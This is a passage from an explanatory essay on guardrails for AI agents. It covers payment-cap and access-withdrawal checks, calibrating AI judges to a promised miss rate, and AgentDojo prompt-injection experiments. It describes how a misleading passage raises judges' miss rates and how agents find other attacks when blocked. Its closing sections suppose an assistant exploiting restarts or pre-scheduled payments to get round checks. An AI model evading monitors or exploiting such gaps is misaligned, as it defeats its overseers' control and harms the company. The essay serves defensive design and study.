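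The practical conclusion about prompts is still reasonable, because attackers who adapt have defeated most of the defences researchers have tested. NIST's advice is sensible even if the proof doesn't establish the need for it. The agency recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating guardrails to cover them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly.

The argument gives no reason to doubt limits on actions. Vassilev lists policy engines and approval procedures among the guardrails, and tells NIST that some prompt could "evade and defeat any defensive infrastructure" around an AI system. But the proof covers only prompts, and a bank's payment cap applies regardless of the prompt. An attacker might find wording that makes the assistant propose a transfer of 5,000, but a bank with a cap of 1,000 would still refuse it.

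Other impossibility results also leave reliable limits possible, though they are easy to misread. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) proves that no fixed formal verifier can certify every policy-compliant case once the cases are complex enough. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) presents a similar result for agents' programs. If a company runs only the programs its verifier can certify, such results mean that it will block some safe programs, not that it will run unsafe ones.

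### The cap, the withdrawal and the personal data rule

Ray adapts the theory of monitors to agents whose actions are irreversible. Assuming the check receives correct facts, it can exactly enforce a rule if and only if every violation happens at a definite moment and the check can recognise that moment from those facts and what it remembers.

The daily cap meets both requirements, because the check only has to store one total for each recipient and day. Each day has its own total, so nothing needs resetting. The date must come from a trusted clock, because an assistant that could supply its own date could start a new total at any time.

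The withdrawal rule needs even less memory because the check stores only one yes-or-no value. That value changes when the company withdraws the assistant's access, and from then on the check blocks everything. Under Ray's assumptions, neither rule has any misses or false blocks, whatever the assistant reads or writes.

Software can also analyse rules like these before they take effect, for example to see whether a rule could ever block anything. For a cap, it only has to examine one recipient, because payments to one don't affect another's total, and it can treat all totals above the cap as the same. This analysis becomes impossible in general if a rule language has two running totals that can go down as well as up and can be tested for zero. Two such totals are enough to imitate any computer program, so Turing's problem applies again. The check could still enforce each rule, but no software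 could find every faulty rule in advance.

The personal data rule is different because a judge has to decide whether each email contains personal data, and the judge can be wrong. The information the judge reads limits how far the company can reduce misses without causing more false blocks. Combining several judges that read the same information can bring the company closer to that limit but not past it. To do better, the company has to supply more information, such as whether the recipient is the customer whose data the email contains.

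#### Promising a miss rate

A company can still try to guarantee that misses stay below a target rate. Ray's method is to collect known violations, have the judge give each one a risk score, and set the blocking threshold low enough to catch nearly all of them. If future violations resemble the collected ones, the average miss rate will not exceed the target.

For a target of 5%, the company needs at least 19 known violations. With fewer, the method can only block everything. If the assistant has 20 opportunities to break the rule in each task, and the company wants violations in at most 5% of tasks, the simplest version of the method divides the target by 20, which raises the minimum to 399 examples. Using whole recorded tasks as the examples avoids this division, but those tasks must resemble the ones the assistant will do in future.

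Ray tested 23 judges on 97 ordinary requests and 35 hostile instructions from AgentDojo. When the target was to miss at most 5% of hostile instructions, every judge blocked everything, because only half of the hostile instructions were used for calibration, which was too few. With a 10% target, one judge, Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, missed 1% of the hostile instructions but blocked 78% of the ordinary requests. With a 20% target, it missed 13.8%, but the true rate could have been 26%.

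These figures probably understate how well judges would perform in a well-designed system. The judges saw short instructions without the surrounding conversation, and the text alone often didn't show whether an instruction was hostile. In a smaller test on 60 actions, mostly clear-cut tool calls, a judge with 7 billion parameters missed 6.4% of violations and blocked only 3% of permitted actions at the 10% target. The share of permitted actions blocked to meet a promised miss rate therefore depends on how clearly the judge can separate them from violations, which a company has to measure on its own data.

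Another experiment shows that judges can score risk better when they are given the source of an instruction. Ray made 123 pairs of cases with identical tool calls and wording. In one case of each pair, the instruction came from the user, and in the other it came from a tool's output and had no authority. A judge given only the action could not have distinguished the two. When the judges were also given the source, the one with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised case the higher risk score in 116 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 and gave equal scores in the rest.

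The promised miss rate doesn't hold when someone attacks the judge, because disguised violations no longer resemble the collected ones. When Ray added one short misleading passage to what the judges read, the miss rate clearly rose for 8 of 11 judges, by 20 to 60 percentage points. The same passage wouldn't affect the cap or the withdrawal rule, since their checks don't read it.

#### What happens when the agent keeps working

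Tests on fixed examples don't show how an agent responds when a check blocks it. Ray therefore ran a small agent on AgentDojo tasks that contained attacks, with and without a judge that could block its tool calls.

| Judge | Tool calls blocked | Attacks that succeeded, of 949 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 | 25.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, lenient threshold | 12% | 30 | 24.3% |
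| 3 billion parameters, strict threshold | 78% | 4 | 18.0% |

The strict judge prevented most of the attacks, but only by blocking more than three quarters of all calls. The lenient judge's smaller effect could be due to chance. Because the thresholds differed, the table doesn't show that smaller judges are safer. In the 560 runs of office tasks, no attack succeeded even without a judge, yet the strict judge blocked 85% of the calls and reduced the share of completed tasks from 26.4% to 16.3%.

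Blocking a call can also lead the agent into a different attack. In a repeat of 389 runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the strict judge, and five succeeded only with it. For the lenient judge, the numbers were 29 and 22. A company therefore can't calculate how safe its agent will be from a guardrail's error rates on recorded calls. It has to test the agent with the guardrail switched on. The agent and both judges were small models by current standards, and stronger judges would probably offer a better trade-off. But the company would still have only an estimated miss rate, with no guarantee that every forbidden email is blocked.

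To get a guarantee, the company can replace the rule with a stricter one, as Schneider's theory allows, and hold every email to an unapproved address. The drawback is that this also holds harmless emails, about 100 a day in the earlier example. If a judge or a person can release some of the held emails, they could again let a harmful one through by mistake.

### What every guarantee assumes

Even the guarantee for the payment cap depends on four assumptions. The first is complete mediation, which means that every payment goes through the check. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an agent that asks a policy engine for permission and a system in which no action can run without the engine's approval. Only the second provides a guarantee, because in the first the agent can act without asking.

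Developers rarely control every route an agent can take to an action. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes a system for applying the same rules to many kinds of agents, but limits its guarantee to actions that go through the tools and controllers connected to that system. Schneider noted that a rule against sending messages works only if its author has found every way to send one, including ways hidden deep in the system. A cap at the bank covers all transfers from the company's account there, but not transfers from an account at another bank.

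The second assumption is that the enforcement code is correct and that the agent can't change it. A proof about an ideal check doesn't cover programming errors in the real one. For example, if the check loses its stored totals whenever it restarts, the assistant can pay a supplier another 1,000 after each restart. Even the proofs for Tether's rules cover only part of its software.

The third assumption is that the check receives true information in time. If a manager withdraws the assistant's access at noon but the message takes ten minutes to reach the check, the assistant can keep making payments until 12:10, even though the check follows its rule.

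Finally, the rule has to cover the harm that the company wants to prevent. Suppose the assistant scheduled a payment for the following week in the morning, before its access was withdrawn at noon. The assistant can then obey the withdrawal rule by doing nothing after noon, and the company will still lose the money. The company could add a rule that the bank releases no payment scheduled by an agent whose access has been withdrawn. Any violation of this rule would happen at a definite moment, and the bank can enforce it.

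Engineers can check the first three assumptions by listing the routes to the bank, reviewing the code and tracing each fact to its source. Checking the fourth requires people who understand the business to imagine what might go wrong. They will probably miss some possibilities, and the company may discover these only after an agent causes a loss without breaking any rule.
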